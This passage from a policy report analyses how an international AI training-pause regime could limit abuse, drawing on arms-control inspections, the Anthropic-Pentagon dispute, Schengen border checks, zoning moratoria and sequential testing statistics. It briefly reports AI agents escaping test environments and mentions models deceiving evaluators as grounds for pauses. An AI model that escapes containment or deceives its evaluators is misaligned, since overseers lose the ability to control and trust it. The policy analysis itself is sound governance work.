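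The rules are probably not the main reason for the absence of abuse, because paying for an inspection would be a trivial expense for most governments. Abuse would also achieve little. Challenge inspections may last no more than 84 hours without the inspected state's consent, and that state may protect sensitive equipment from view, so *bT* in the earlier inequality is close to zero. A drug company that can delay a rival by 30 months with a lawsuit has a much stronger temptation.

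The silence is more probably due to states' reluctance to use the procedure at all. An accuser might have to reveal its intelligence sources, and an inspection that found nothing would give the accused a public victory. Even states with serious grievances have chosen other methods. Britain suffered a nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, and Ukraine accuses Russia of using chemical agents in the war. Both asked the convention's inspectorate to collect or analyse samples on their own territory, but neither is known to have demanded access to a site in Russia.

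If requesting a pause caused a diplomatic crisis, states might stay quiet about real dangers. Eliminating harassment would not be worth making the procedure unusable.

### Elon Musk and the 2023 letter

People already suspect AI companies of calling for restraint to catch up. Elon Musk signed the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. That same month he registered a new AI company in Nevada, and in April news outlets reported that he had bought thousands of chips for an AI project. He announced the company, xAI, in July and released its first chatbot, Grok, in November. Musk had co-founded OpenAI, the company with the most to lose from the pause, but he left its board in 2018 and later became a fierce critic of the company.

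The terms of the letter would have suited him. Since xAI had no model yet, it could have spent the six months hiring staff, buying chips and training anything up to the level of GPT-4 without breaking the pause, while OpenAI would have had to stop work on its next model. Any pause that applies only above a capability threshold gives the companies below it this advantage, whatever its supporters intend.

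There is also evidence that Musk was sincere. He had warned about the dangers of AI since at least 2014 and had given money to the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, years before he founded xAI. He later said he had known the letter would be futile but had wanted to be on record as recommending a pause. He could have both feared AI and wanted to overtake OpenAI.

Most of the letter's other signatories had no AI company to protect, but Musk's signature gave opponents an easy way to dismiss their arguments. A regulator that ordered a pause at a competitor's request would invite the same dismissal, even if the evidence were sound.

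### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

A government can also have mixed motives when it declares an AI company dangerous. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to let the models be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he would either label it a supply-chain risk, which would bar it from sensitive military contracts, or invoke a law that treats a company's products as essential to national security. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that the military needed it.

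Anthropic still refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors from doing any business with the company. The Pentagon completed the paperwork the following week. Two courts then reviewed designations made under different laws and reached opposite conclusions.

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The entire justification was a four-page memorandum, written after the announcements of February 27, which said Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic has no access to the models once the Pentagon has deployed them, and the government eventually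 stopped defending the claim. Lin concluded that Anthropic could readily have corrected the mistake if officials had given it notice and a chance to respond.

Other evidence suggested that officials did not believe their own warning. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, the under secretary who had written the memorandum emailed Anthropic's chief executive that they were "very close" to a contract. The government later discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos.

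In April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation during the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

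The majority accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority also rejected the free speech and due process claims that had succeeded in California. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

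Both rulings still stood in November. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

OpenAI, a rival, benefited from the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, announcing its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. But nothing in the California ruling suggests that OpenAI asked for the designation, and some of its employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. The case is better evidence that a government may punish a company it dislikes than that competitors will arrange the punishment.

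It also shows how little protection courts may offer against a short pause. According to Metz, in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the California court first blocked the government on March 27, four weeks after the announcement. The appeals court took more than six months to decide its case. Most of the 2026 training pauses would have ended before either court gave a final ruling, and a series of them could do serious damage without a judge reviewing any in time. Judges may also hesitate to overrule officials who invoke national security, as an agency ordering an AI pause almost certainly would.

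### What a pause regime could borrow

Limiting who can trigger a pause would be the simplest protection. Under the Hatch-Waxman Act, the party that profits from the delay starts it by filing a lawsuit. A pause agency could accept evidence from anyone but stop a run only after its own staff had examined it and found real grounds for concern. Rivals should still be allowed to submit evidence, because they are among the few organisations able to recognise a dangerous model. They should have to disclose what they would gain from a pause and hand over the results of all their tests, including those that found nothing, because selective evidence destroyed trust in the model of two competing labs.

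The MIRI draft already leaves the decision to the agency, but its vetoes protect only the developers that Washington or Beijing wants to protect. Washington might support a pause order against an American company in Anthropic's position. Both arms control treaties bar states involved in a dispute from voting on it. The same rule here would prevent a state from approving a pause against its own rival, but it would also remove the vetoes that may persuade the United States and China to join.

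A charge for failed complaints that is large enough to deter harassers would also keep most honest labs quiet. In the example at the start of this section, a harasser who knew its claim was false would earn $19 million, so a charge slightly above that amount for every failed complaint would deter it. But an honest lab that gains nothing from a pause, and whose suspicions prove correct 16% of the time as in the first section's example, would expect to pay about $17 million for each warning, including the cost of the complaint.

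Penalties should therefore apply only to complaints made in bad faith, as they do for abusive requests under the two treaties. Bad faith is hard to prove, and if the agency could prove it in one false complaint out of four, the fine in the example would have to exceed $76 million. Temporarily suspending the right to make requests, as the test-ban treaty allows, may work better against repeat offenders because it would affect even a rich company or state. The agency should still accept information from a suspended complainant, but it could require another source to confirm the evidence before acting.

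Faster checking gives everyone less reason to file false complaints. If the agency needed three days instead of a month, the false complaint in the example would gain its author $1 million after costs instead of $19 million. A fine of a little over $4 million would then be enough to deter it, even if the agency proved only one case in four. Faster checking would also reduce the harm to a developer whose model was safe, without discouraging honest complainants. But some dangers will take longer to check, and a clever harasser would choose to complain about those.

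The developer should normally have a chance to answer before the order takes effect. The test-ban treaty's 72 hours would have been plenty of time for Anthropic to explain that it could not switch off the Pentagon's models. If the danger were too urgent for that, the agency could stop the run first and hear the developer within 72 hours. Evaluators with no stake in the outcome should then check the evidence. They should not be on loan from a competing lab or from a government whose companies would benefit from the delay.

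## Caps on renewals and cooling-off periods

Faster checks and neutral evaluators would make each pause fairer, but an honest agency could still stop the same developer repeatedly. A renewal cap limits how many times the agency can extend a pause, and a cooling-off period sets how long it must wait before imposing another. Lawmakers have long used such limits in other fields. Congress, for example, allowed brand-name drug companies only one automatic stay per generic application.

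### Limits in trade, zoning and court rules

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) may temporarily restrict imports when a surge seriously harms a domestic industry. A government normally has to investigate first, but the WTO's *Agreement on Safeguards* allows a provisional measure when delay would cause damage that is hard to repair. Like a provisional pause, the measure rests on a preliminary finding and lasts only while the authorities check it, for 200 days at most. It should be a tariff increase, which the government should promptly refund if the investigation does not establish serious injury or a threat of it, even if the danger has not been ruled out.

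The agreement also sets a cooling-off period. After a measure ends, the government can't restrict the same product again for two years or for as long as the measure lasted, whichever is longer. But it may repeat a measure of 180 days or less once a year has passed since the last one began, provided it has used no more than two in the previous five years. This allows about three short measures every five years, which would restrict the product roughly 30% of the time. A 200-day measure followed by the two-year wait would restrict it only 22% of the time, so governments have a reason to keep their measures short.

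Section 65858 of California's Government Code limits how long a city can temporarily ban a land use. A city council can block a type of building or business while it works on new zoning rules, but the first ban lasts only 45 days. The council can extend it by ten and a half months and then by another year, for a total of two years. The original ban and each extension require a four-fifths vote and a finding of a current and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare. Ten days before a ban or extension expires, the council must report in writing on what it has done about the problem that led to the ban.

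The law also prevents a council from extending a temporary ban by changing its boundaries. Any later temporary ban that covers even part of the same property lapses when the first one does, and the council can impose a new ban only in response to a different event or set of circumstances. A pause treaty could copy this by treating all models trained from the same weights as one target, whatever the developer calls them.

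Judges have enforced the Californian standard. *Mere inquiries about potential land uses is insufficient* (2019) describes how Huntington Park, a small city near Los Angeles, extended a ban after receiving inquiries about possible land uses. An appeals court ruled that inquiries alone did not justify the extension.

American federal judges face much shorter limits when they issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side. Under Rule 65 (*Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*), the order lasts up to 14 days. The judge can extend it for a similar period for good cause, so it can run for 28 days, or longer if the other side agrees. The order must state why the harm would be irreparable and why the judge did not wait for a hearing. In *Sampson v. Murray* (1974), the Supreme Court held that an order that runs past the limit must meet the requirements for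 a preliminary injunction, which judges grant only after notifying the other side.

Arms control agreements have limited inspections by number instead of by time. Under the Vienna Document, an agreement on military transparency in Europe and Central Asia, no state has to accept more than three inspections of a suspect area in a year, or more than one from the same country. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 18 inspections a year until it expired in February 2026. The MIRI draft similarly limits challenge inspections to twenty per country.

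An annual quota suits inspections because each one is short, but three pauses could last three days or a whole year. Those subject to a quota could also manipulate it. Three friendly governments could use up a country's inspection quota under the Vienna Document, and a developer could welcome a few trivial pauses in January to avoid any more that year.

The trade, zoning and court rules all let officials replace a temporary measure with a longer one. A provisional tariff can become a full safeguard, a new zoning plan can replace a temporary ban, and a judge can follow a restraining order with an injunction. Officials who still see a danger when the temporary measure expires can therefore act on it lawfully. European governments that wanted to keep border checks had no lasting alternative, which may be one reason they stretched the rules.

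### How European border checks outlasted a six-month cap

The 29 countries of the Schengen area have agreed not to check people at the borders between them. A country may temporarily reintroduce checks if it faces a serious threat to public policy or internal security. Until 2024, the Schengen Borders Code, the EU law on these checks, normally limited checks for foreseeable threats to six months.

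Six countries, including Austria, Germany and France, introduced border checks around the time of the 2015 migration crisis and the Paris terrorist attacks, and kept them for years. Austria at first relied on recommendations from the Council of the EU, which could allow longer checks in exceptional circumstances. After these ran out in November 2017, it declared a new six-month period each time the last was about to end. Other governments did the same, announcing a new threat or rewording the old one as the limit approached.

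A traveller known in court as NW challenged the renewal of border controls after Austria fined him €36 in 2019 for refusing to show his passport at the Slovenian border. On April 26, 2022, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled against Austria. Migration Law Clinic's *Legality of Reintroduction of Internal Border Controls* (2022) reports that the court held that a country could not keep such controls for more than six months unless there was a new threat. eucrim's *CJEU Rules on Reintroduction of Internal Border Checks* adds that the new threat had to be distinct from the original one and that Austria had not shown any. The court reasoned that six months gave a government enough time to bring a threat under control by other means. The Advocate General, who advises the court, had argued that absolute time limits could not govern a state's responsibility for its security.

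The ruling did not require a gap between periods, so a government facing a distinct new threat could start a new period the next day. Cebulak and Morvillo noted in *Schengen Restored* (2022) that the court also left parts of its strict rules unclear, which gave governments room to interpret them.

The checks continued, and national courts were slow to respond. An Austrian academic sued over an identity check by German police in June 2022. Bavaria's highest administrative court ruled in March 2025 that the check was unlawful because Germany had not shown a new threat. The six-month period in question had ended more than two years earlier.

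### The 2024 reform

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1717* (2024) gave governments more time but required them to justify long checks in more detail. The table shows the steps for a foreseeable threat. If a threat is unforeseeable, a government can act at once, but for no more than one month at first and three months in total.

| Time since the checks began | What the law requires |
|---|---|
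| Before the start | The government gives its reasons, normally four weeks ahead |
| 6 months | The government adds a risk assessment to any further extension |
| 12 months | The European Commission gives an opinion on whether the checks are necessary and proportionate, and the government reports on how they have worked |
| 2 years | The checks end, unless the government shows a "major exceptional situation" that justifies up to six more months |
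| 2½ years | The government may add a final period of up to six months, and the Commission issues a recommendation on whether it is lawful |
| 3 years | The checks end |

A threat counts as the same if the government relies on the same grounds as for the original checks. But governments write those grounds themselves, and the amended articles still require no gap between one set of checks and the next. Slovenia abstained from the vote on the reform because it saw no sufficient guarantee that long-lasting checks would end. It warned that they could continue after a "short-term lifting of the measure".

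After years of evasion, the limit for a single foreseeable threat rose from six months to as many as three years. Migration and terrorism rarely disappear in six months, so the longer cap is more realistic and may be easier to enforce. But an agency that regularly overran its limit on training pauses might expect lawmakers to relax it.

### Border checks in 2026

The Commission's list, *Member States’ notifications of the temporary reintroduction of border control* (2026), shows 500 notices of border checks that governments had sent by August 10, 2026. Fourteen of the periods listed began in 2026. In ten of them, the government described the threat as "continued" or "continuous" rather than new.

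The details still changed with events. Denmark's notice for November 2025 linked the risk of terrorism to the conflict between Israel and Hamas. Its notice for May 2026 referred to Israel and Iran instead, and its July notice cited a conflict between Iran and both the United States and Israel. The Danish government may have been sincere each time, but a judge would find it hard to say whether the notices described one threat or three separate ones.

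On June 2, the European Commission issued opinions on nine countries whose border checks had lasted more than a year. It accepted that their concerns were genuine but recommended phasing the checks out, partly because police could use spot checks and vehicle tracking instead (European Commission, *Commission issues opinions on temporary internal border controls in Schengen Area*, 2026). Germany, which had by then been checking travellers at all its land borders for more than 20 months, rejected the request two days later (Euronews, *Germany rejects EU request to scrap internal border controls*, 2026).

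The German government argues that its border checks have greatly reduced migration pressure. Asylum applications fell by 51% in 2025 and by another 35% in early 2026, but OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, attributes this mainly to fewer irregular migrants entering the EU. The government's argument is hard to refute because it can treat a rise in applications as evidence of a growing threat and a fall as evidence that the checks work. An AI agency could similarly treat a quiet year after several pauses as evidence that the pauses worked.

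Germany's two years were due to end in mid-September 2026. Rhein-Zeitung's *Innenminister Dobrindt verlängert Grenzkontrollen* (2026) reports that in July the interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, defended keeping the checks partly by citing Ceuta, a Spanish city in North Africa that large numbers of migrants had recently entered irregularly. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Dobrindt will Grenzkontrollen bis mindestens Mitte März* (2026) reports that Germany had already extended the checks three times and has now notified the Commission that they will continue until March 15, 2027.

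If the events in Ceuta count as a new threat, the time limit on Germany's border checks restarts. If they are part of the old threat, Germany has begun the first of its two exceptional extensions and must stop the checks by September 2027. France has also prolonged its checks, from November 2026 to the end of April 2027 (Brémont, 2026, *Contrôles aux frontières Schengen prolongés en France*). French police have checked travellers at these borders since 2015.

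Not every government ignored the limits. Despite its objections to long-lasting checks, Slovenia had introduced its own on the borders with Croatia and Hungary. These ended on June 11, nine days after the Commission's opinion, and Slovenia had not renewed them by August. During an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in 2025, Slovakia used the law much as its drafters intended. It introduced checks for a month, extended them for two more and lifted them early, after about six weeks.

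Slovakia's task was easier because veterinarians can tell when an outbreak is over, whereas no single event marks the end of a terrorist threat. An agency could make its pauses more like Slovakia's checks by stating in each order which test result or safeguard would end the pause. Someone outside the agency should also decide whether a threat is new. The Schengen rules let each government make that judgement first, and the courts took years to correct it.

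### How much of the time a developer can be stopped

A cooling-off period sets a firm limit on how much of the time an agency can stop the same target. If a pause lasts *d* days, including any extensions, and the agency must then wait *g* days, the largest share in the long run is

*d*/(*d* + *g*).

Repeated 60-day pauses with 60-day gaps between them can stop a developer half the time. With 180-day gaps, the limit is 25%. The share can be somewhat higher in a single year. A developer paused on January 1 could face a second 60-day pause from late August and lose 120 days, or 33% of the year.

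Without a gap between them, pauses take up 100% of the time however short each one is, as with the back-to-back six-month periods of European border checks. The WTO rule requires a gap at least as long as the measure, so a government can restrict a product for no more than half of the time, apart from an exception for short measures and easier terms for developing countries.

The formula also shows why drafters have to define carefully what the limit applies to. If it applies to each model separately, a developer with four models in training could have one of them on hold at all times. If it applies to the whole company, a brief pause of one small run would protect all the others from being paused until the gap ended.

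### The danger of waiting

The main objection to a cooling-off period is that AI changes too quickly. The evaluator METR reported in November 2026 that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At that rate, horizons roughly triple during a 180-day gap, so a finding that a developer's model was safe in January is weak evidence about the model it is training in July. Horizons would grow about a hundredfold during the two-year wait in the WTO agreement.

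A cooling-off period could have prevented an agency from ordering a justified pause at OpenAI in 2026. The company restarted its largest run on August 28, 23 days before the escape that led to its second pause. A 60-day cooling-off period for the whole company would have lasted until late October. Until then, an agency could not have ordered OpenAI to stop, though the company could still have stopped voluntarily.

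The first section's example, in which a training run had an 11.6% chance of a pause and a 1.8% chance of being both dangerous and caught, gives a rough idea of the harm. Suppose again that a catastrophe does a hundred times as much harm as a pause, and that every dangerous run that continues causes a catastrophe. For each run during the gap, a strict ban on new pauses then prevents 0.116 pauses on average but causes expected harm equal to 1.8 pauses, about 15 times as much as it prevents.

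That comparison leaves out the damage that false alarms do to the treaty. If the treaty's survival would prevent one more such catastrophe, the ban is worthwhile only if each false alarm has more than about a 17% chance of driving a major power out. A risk that high is conceivable after a long series of pauses but seems unlikely after one or two, so a strict cooling-off period that starts with the first pause would probably do more harm than good.

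Shortening both the pauses and the gaps between them would reduce the danger. The maximum share of time that training can be paused depends only on the ratio of the gap *g* to the pause length *d*, but how much AI capabilities grow during a gap depends on the length of the gap itself.

| Pause | Gap | Largest share of time stopped | Growth of AI time horizons during the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 60 days | 50% | 1.5 times |
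| 60 days | 180 days | 25% | 3.1 times |
| 10 days | 30 days | 25% | 1.2 times |

A 10-day pause with a 30-day gap protects the same share of a developer's training time as a 60-day pause with a 180-day gap, and the agency has to wait only 30 days before it can order another pause. But ten days is often too short to check the evidence. OpenAI needed 25 days to confirm that Astra had reached its Critical level. Stopping and restarting a large run is also disruptive in itself, so six 10-day pauses may disrupt a developer more than one 60-day pause.

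During the gap, the agency could also use milder measures, such as continuing to test, requiring more monitoring or restricting only the riskiest tasks, as Anthropic did when it restarted its training in stages. The Commission also recommended spot checks instead of border controls. These measures would be too weak for a model that was about to escape, but they would let the agency gather evidence.

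### Limits on each finding and an override for new evidence

Drafters could apply the cooling-off period to each reason for a pause rather than to each developer. If an agency paused a run over its cyber capabilities and found nothing, it would have to wait before pausing the run again for that reason. It could still pause the run immediately if the model showed signs of deceiving its evaluators. California's zoning law similarly permits a new ban in response to a different event.

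This would have allowed a pause in September 2026 if the treaty defined findings narrowly, because the July break-in and the September escape involved different flaws. Under a broad definition, such as "agents escaping from test environments", both would count as the same finding and the second pause would be unlawful, so the definition could matter more than the number of days.

A narrow definition has its own risk, because an agency could use several findings in turn. With 60-day pauses and a 180-day gap for each finding, four findings are enough to stop a developer permanently. The agency could cite cyber capabilities for the first 60 days, biological risks for the next 60, then deception, then weak security. By day 241 it could return to cyber capabilities. An overall ceiling, such as 120 days of pauses a year for one developer, would prevent this, but the original objection would return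 once the developer had used up its 120 days.

An override for new evidence would make any of these limits safer. The agency could order a pause during the gap, or beyond the ceiling, if it had evidence that it could not have obtained during the last pause. Under this condition, the agency would have to present everything it knew at the start. Otherwise, if it discovered three problems at once, it could reveal them one at a time and get a separate pause for each.

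The Schengen record suggests that an override becomes routine if the authority that wants to use it also decides whether the evidence is new. An independent panel could decide instead. In an emergency, the pause could begin immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the panel confirmed it. The agency could misuse even these short pauses, so each time the panel rejected one, the agency might temporarily lose the right to act without the panel's prior approval. Drafters could also require a larger majority for each new pause.

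A similar problem arises at the end of a pause if the agency is still waiting for data. A developer that knows the order will lapse on day 60 has a reason to hand over its records slowly. The treaty could stop counting days toward the limit while the developer withholds data the evaluators have requested. It could also allow longer pauses by consent, as Rule 65 does, since a developer that expects to be cleared may prefer waiting another week to restarting under suspicion.

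### Preparing for the expiry date

A fixed end date also changes what developers do while they wait. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers time limits for a whole treaty that restricts training compute. A fixed limit is easy to verify, has many precedents and can serve as a stopgap while the parties work out better conditions for relaxing the rules. But developers who are confident that the parties won't renew the treaty may spend the time preparing to expand as soon as it ends. Lobbyists can also concentrate their efforts on the end date.

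Finke therefore rates fixed time limits low for accuracy, meaning how well the end of the restrictions matches the end of the danger. Progress in safety research and in society's ability to cope with AI scores high on accuracy, but only medium on how easily the parties can verify it. None of the comparable treaties Finke surveyed, including those on nuclear weapons and warships, sets specific criteria for when the whole treaty has achieved its purpose.

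The same incentives apply to a 60-day pause on a smaller scale. Suppose the developer uses the time to collect data, improve its code and install more chips, and can then train 25% faster. The developer would make up 45 of the 60 lost days during a 180-day gap, so the pause would delay it by only about two weeks. This is no loss if the pause was meant only to give evaluators time to check the model. It matters more if the agency was counting on the delay itself, for example to let other countries improve their defences.

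A known end date at least gives developers less reason to rush before a pause. An agency could keep some of this advantage by setting a maximum length and letting the pause end sooner if the developer meets a condition, such as the security requirements OpenAI met before restarting its largest run. The developer would then have a reason to spend the pause on safeguards, because finishing them early would let it resume early.

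Finke recommends a similar combination for the treaty as a whole. The treaty would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the compute limit. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end.

New START illustrates the risk of leaving a renewal decision to the last moment. Finke recounts that the two sides renewed the treaty only a month before its ten-year term ended, and that Russia suspended its participation before the five-year extension was over. A pause agency could reduce this risk by deciding on any extension perhaps ten days before the pause expires, the same lead time California requires for city councils' reports. The developer would then know whether to recall its engineers, and the evaluators would still have time to answer an objection.

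## Requiring stronger evidence for each new pause

An escalating evidence standard would let the agency order a new pause at any time, provided it had stronger evidence or a larger majority than it had for the previous one. A cooling-off period instead blocks any new pause for a fixed time, however strong the evidence is.

### Error budgets

The statistical argument for requiring stronger evidence for each new pause is that the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of reviews. With a 5% false positive rate, ten independent reviews of safe runs have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, and fifty have a 92% chance.

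The agency could instead limit the chance of a false alarm across all its reviews. It could allow a false positive rate of 5% in the first review, 2.5% in the second, 1.25% in the third and so on. These rates never add up to more than 10%, and the chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed their sum, even if the errors are not independent.

The price is that the agency misses more dangerous runs. Suppose the test scores of safe and dangerous runs form two overlapping bell curves, and the test catches 90% of dangerous runs when its false positive rate is 10%, as in the first section's example. Halving the permitted rate each time then has this effect:

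| Review | False positive rate | Dangerous runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 82% |
| Second | 2.5% | 73% |
| Third | 1.25% | 63% |
| Fifth | 0.3% | 43% |
| Tenth | 0.01% | 12% |

This budget shrinks with every review, whether or not the review leads to a pause. A standard that rises only after a pause is milder, but it doesn't limit the total number of false alarms. Suppose all the runs are safe, and the false alarm rate starts at 5% and halves after each pause. The first false alarm then comes after 20 reviews on average, the second after 40 more and the third after another 80. That is three false alarms in about 140 reviews, compared with seven at a constant 5% rate.

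### Repeated tests in clinical trials

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they analyse a trial several times before it ends. The software company SAS explains in *The SEQDESIGN Procedure* that repeated tests raise the chance of a false positive. With five tests at the 5% level, the chance is about 14%.

Pocock (1977) limited false positives from repeated analyses by using the same stricter significance level at each one. O'Brien and Fleming (1979) made the level extremely strict at first and relaxed it as data accumulated. The table compares both methods with a halving budget. All three limit the overall chance of a false positive to 5%.

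| Analysis | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Halving budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.0005% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 4.1% | 0.2% |

The O'Brien-Fleming limits for clinical trials require the strongest evidence at the first analysis and less at each later one, the reverse of an escalating standard. Early results come from few patients, so researchers stop the trial early only if the effect is overwhelming, and they reserve most of the allowed chance of a false positive for the final analysis, when they have the most data. By the same logic, an agency that tests one training run repeatedly should demand the strongest evidence at the start.

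But a dangerous model might escape before the fifth test. Researchers can also stop a trial early for safety, and SAS gives the example of a cholesterol drug trial that would end early if the drug seemed harmful or unexpectedly effective. Unlike the tests in a trial, serial pauses often concern different training runs, so the evidence does not accumulate on a single question. The trials show that an agency should account for repeated testing, but they do not show that its standard should rise each time.

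### Refilling the budget after a true alarm

A halving budget never recovers, even if the agency turns out to be right. Foster and Stine (2008) proposed alpha-investing as an alternative, where alpha is a test's permitted false positive rate. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016) describes how the tester starts with some "wealth", spends part of it on each test and earns more with each discovery, which for a pause agency would be an alarm.

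*Generalized Alpha Investing* (2013) gives the formula. If the tester has wealth *W* and runs a test with false positive rate *a*, then

- without an alarm, wealth falls to *W* − *a*/(1 − *a*)
- with an alarm, wealth rises to *W* + *ω*, where *ω* is a fixed reward.

Suppose an agency starts with a wealth of 5%, risks half its remaining wealth on each review and earns 5% for each alarm. After two reviews without an alarm, its wealth is 1.25%, so the third review can have a false positive rate of about 0.6%. If that review raises an alarm, the agency's wealth rises to 6.25%, and the fourth review can have a false positive rate of about 3%.

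Foster and Stine's method gives the reward even for a false alarm, because the tester may never learn the truth. A pause agency checks its alarms, so it could withhold the reward until evaluators confirmed the danger. Only confirmed dangers would then reduce the evidence required for the next pause.

Alpha-investing limits a quantity close to the false alarm ratio, which is the expected number of false alarms divided by the sum of the expected number of all alarms and a small constant. Researchers often set the limit at 5% or 10%. A pause agency would need a much higher limit, because if it rightly pauses training at a 10% probability of danger, up to nine in ten of its pauses may be false alarms.

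The method has two weaknesses, both described in *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (2017). One is "alpha-death", in which a long series of tests with nothing to find uses up the wealth. In the example above, after ten quiet reviews the agency would be allowed a false positive rate of only about 0.002% in the eleventh, so it could hardly ever order a pause. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (2021) calls alpha-death the biggest practical problem in applying these methods to automated alarms.

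The other weakness is "piggybacking". A tester who has built up wealth from past discoveries spends it on a burst of false ones when real effects become rarer. *Cost-aware Generalized α-investing for Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2022) reports a simulation in which one version of the method made eight false discoveries after the proportion of real effects changed. An agency that had confirmed several dangers could similarly rely on its reputation to order pauses on weak evidence.

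Both problems shrink if old results gradually count for less. If each result loses 10% of its weight every month, a year-old false alarm has 28% of its original weight. An agency would then recover from a run of false alarms without first finding a real danger.

### Larger majorities for longer emergencies

Lawyers have proposed raising the required majority instead of the required evidence. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the Yale law professor Ackerman (2004) suggested in *The Emergency Constitution* that governments should be able to detain terrorism suspects on less evidence than usual, but only during a short emergency. Each extension would need a larger majority than the last, a rule he called a "supermajoritarian escalator". Section 37 of South Africa's constitution, reproduced in ICT Policy Africa's *Chapter 2*, already contained a simpler version.

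| Stage | Ackerman's proposal | South Africa, section 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Executive alone, for one or two weeks | Up to 21 days |
| First extension | Simple majority, for two or three months | Majority of all members, for up to three months |
| Second extension | 60%, for two months | 60%, for up to three months |
| Third extension | 70%, for two months | 60%, for up to three months |
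| Later extensions | 80%, for two months each | 60%, for up to three months each |

Ackerman expects the escalator to make emergencies milder as well as shorter, because a president who will soon need votes from the opposition has a reason to use the powers carefully. The escalator also lets legislators who have voted for two extensions oppose the third without looking weak on terrorism.

Ackerman prefers the escalator to a fixed cap like Poland's, which allows 90 days and one extension of 60. Under a cap, emergency powers end even if the danger continues, and he thinks this invites governments to break the law. European border checks offer some support for this view.

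Once an emergency had ended, the majority needed to declare a new one would also fall back, from 80% to 70% after two months, then to 60% and finally to 50%. This is a legal equivalent of giving older results less weight.

Ackerman admits that needing more votes gives a government more reason to hide its mistakes. He would therefore give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, with immediate access to all documents. A pause agency that needed a 70% vote would likewise be tempted to leave out reassuring test results, so council members who opposed the last pause should be able to see everything.

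*Self-Defeating Proposals* (Vermeule, 2006) objects that Ackerman's account of politicians' motives rules out his own remedy. If frightened politicians sacrifice liberty to reassure voters, they seem to have little reason to adopt a rule that stops them. A treaty negotiated before any crisis might partly avoid this problem. *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (Tribe and Gudridge, 2004) criticises the scheme as vague, for instance about the powers it would grant.

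South Africa's experience shows two further problems. When Ackerman wrote, the African National Congress held 266 of the 400 seats in parliament, 26 more than the 60% threshold required, so the higher threshold gave the opposition no power. The party won only 159 seats in 2024, so the same rule now requires support from several parties. The second problem is that the government can avoid the threshold by using a different law. During the Covid pandemic, it declared a state of disaster under an ordinary statute, which let a minister extend the declaration month by month without a parliamentary vote. The state of disaster lasted two years.

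For AI pauses, the larger problem is that a bigger majority does not necessarily mean stronger evidence, since countries may vote with their allies whatever the tests show. Raising the required majority for each new pause would also have no effect at first under the MIRI draft, because the council would have only two members, each with a veto, and no majority between half and all of them is possible.

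### Repeat petitions from prisoners

American law on prisoners' petitions raises the standard of evidence itself. Prisoners can petition a federal court for a writ of habeas corpus, asking it to decide whether their detention is lawful. According to a historical note in the U.S. Code's *Finality of determination* (2023), one person filed 50 petitions in less than five years, and 119 people filed 597 between them.

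Before 1996, a court could refuse a repeat petition unless it raised a new ground that the prisoner had not deliberately held back. Congress then made the rule much stricter for prisoners convicted in state courts:

1. The court must dismiss any claim that the prisoner has made in an earlier petition.
2. It must also dismiss a new claim unless the claim relies on a new constitutional rule that applies retroactively, or on facts the prisoner could not have discovered earlier through reasonable effort.
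3. New facts must show, by clear and convincing evidence, that no reasonable judge or jury would have convicted the prisoner if the constitution had been followed.
4. Three appeals judges decide within 30 days whether the petition appears to meet these conditions. Neither side can appeal.

An exception for new grounds can let in many cases at once. In April 2016 the Supreme Court made one of its earlier sentencing decisions retroactive. U.S. Courts (2016) reports that filings in the category that includes requests for repeat petitions rose from 4,786 to 13,758 in a year. Filings had fallen to 3,544 in the year to September 2025, according to U.S. Courts' *Table B-1* (2025). A new test that cast doubt on earlier safety findings could similarly lead to pause orders against many AI developers in the same month.

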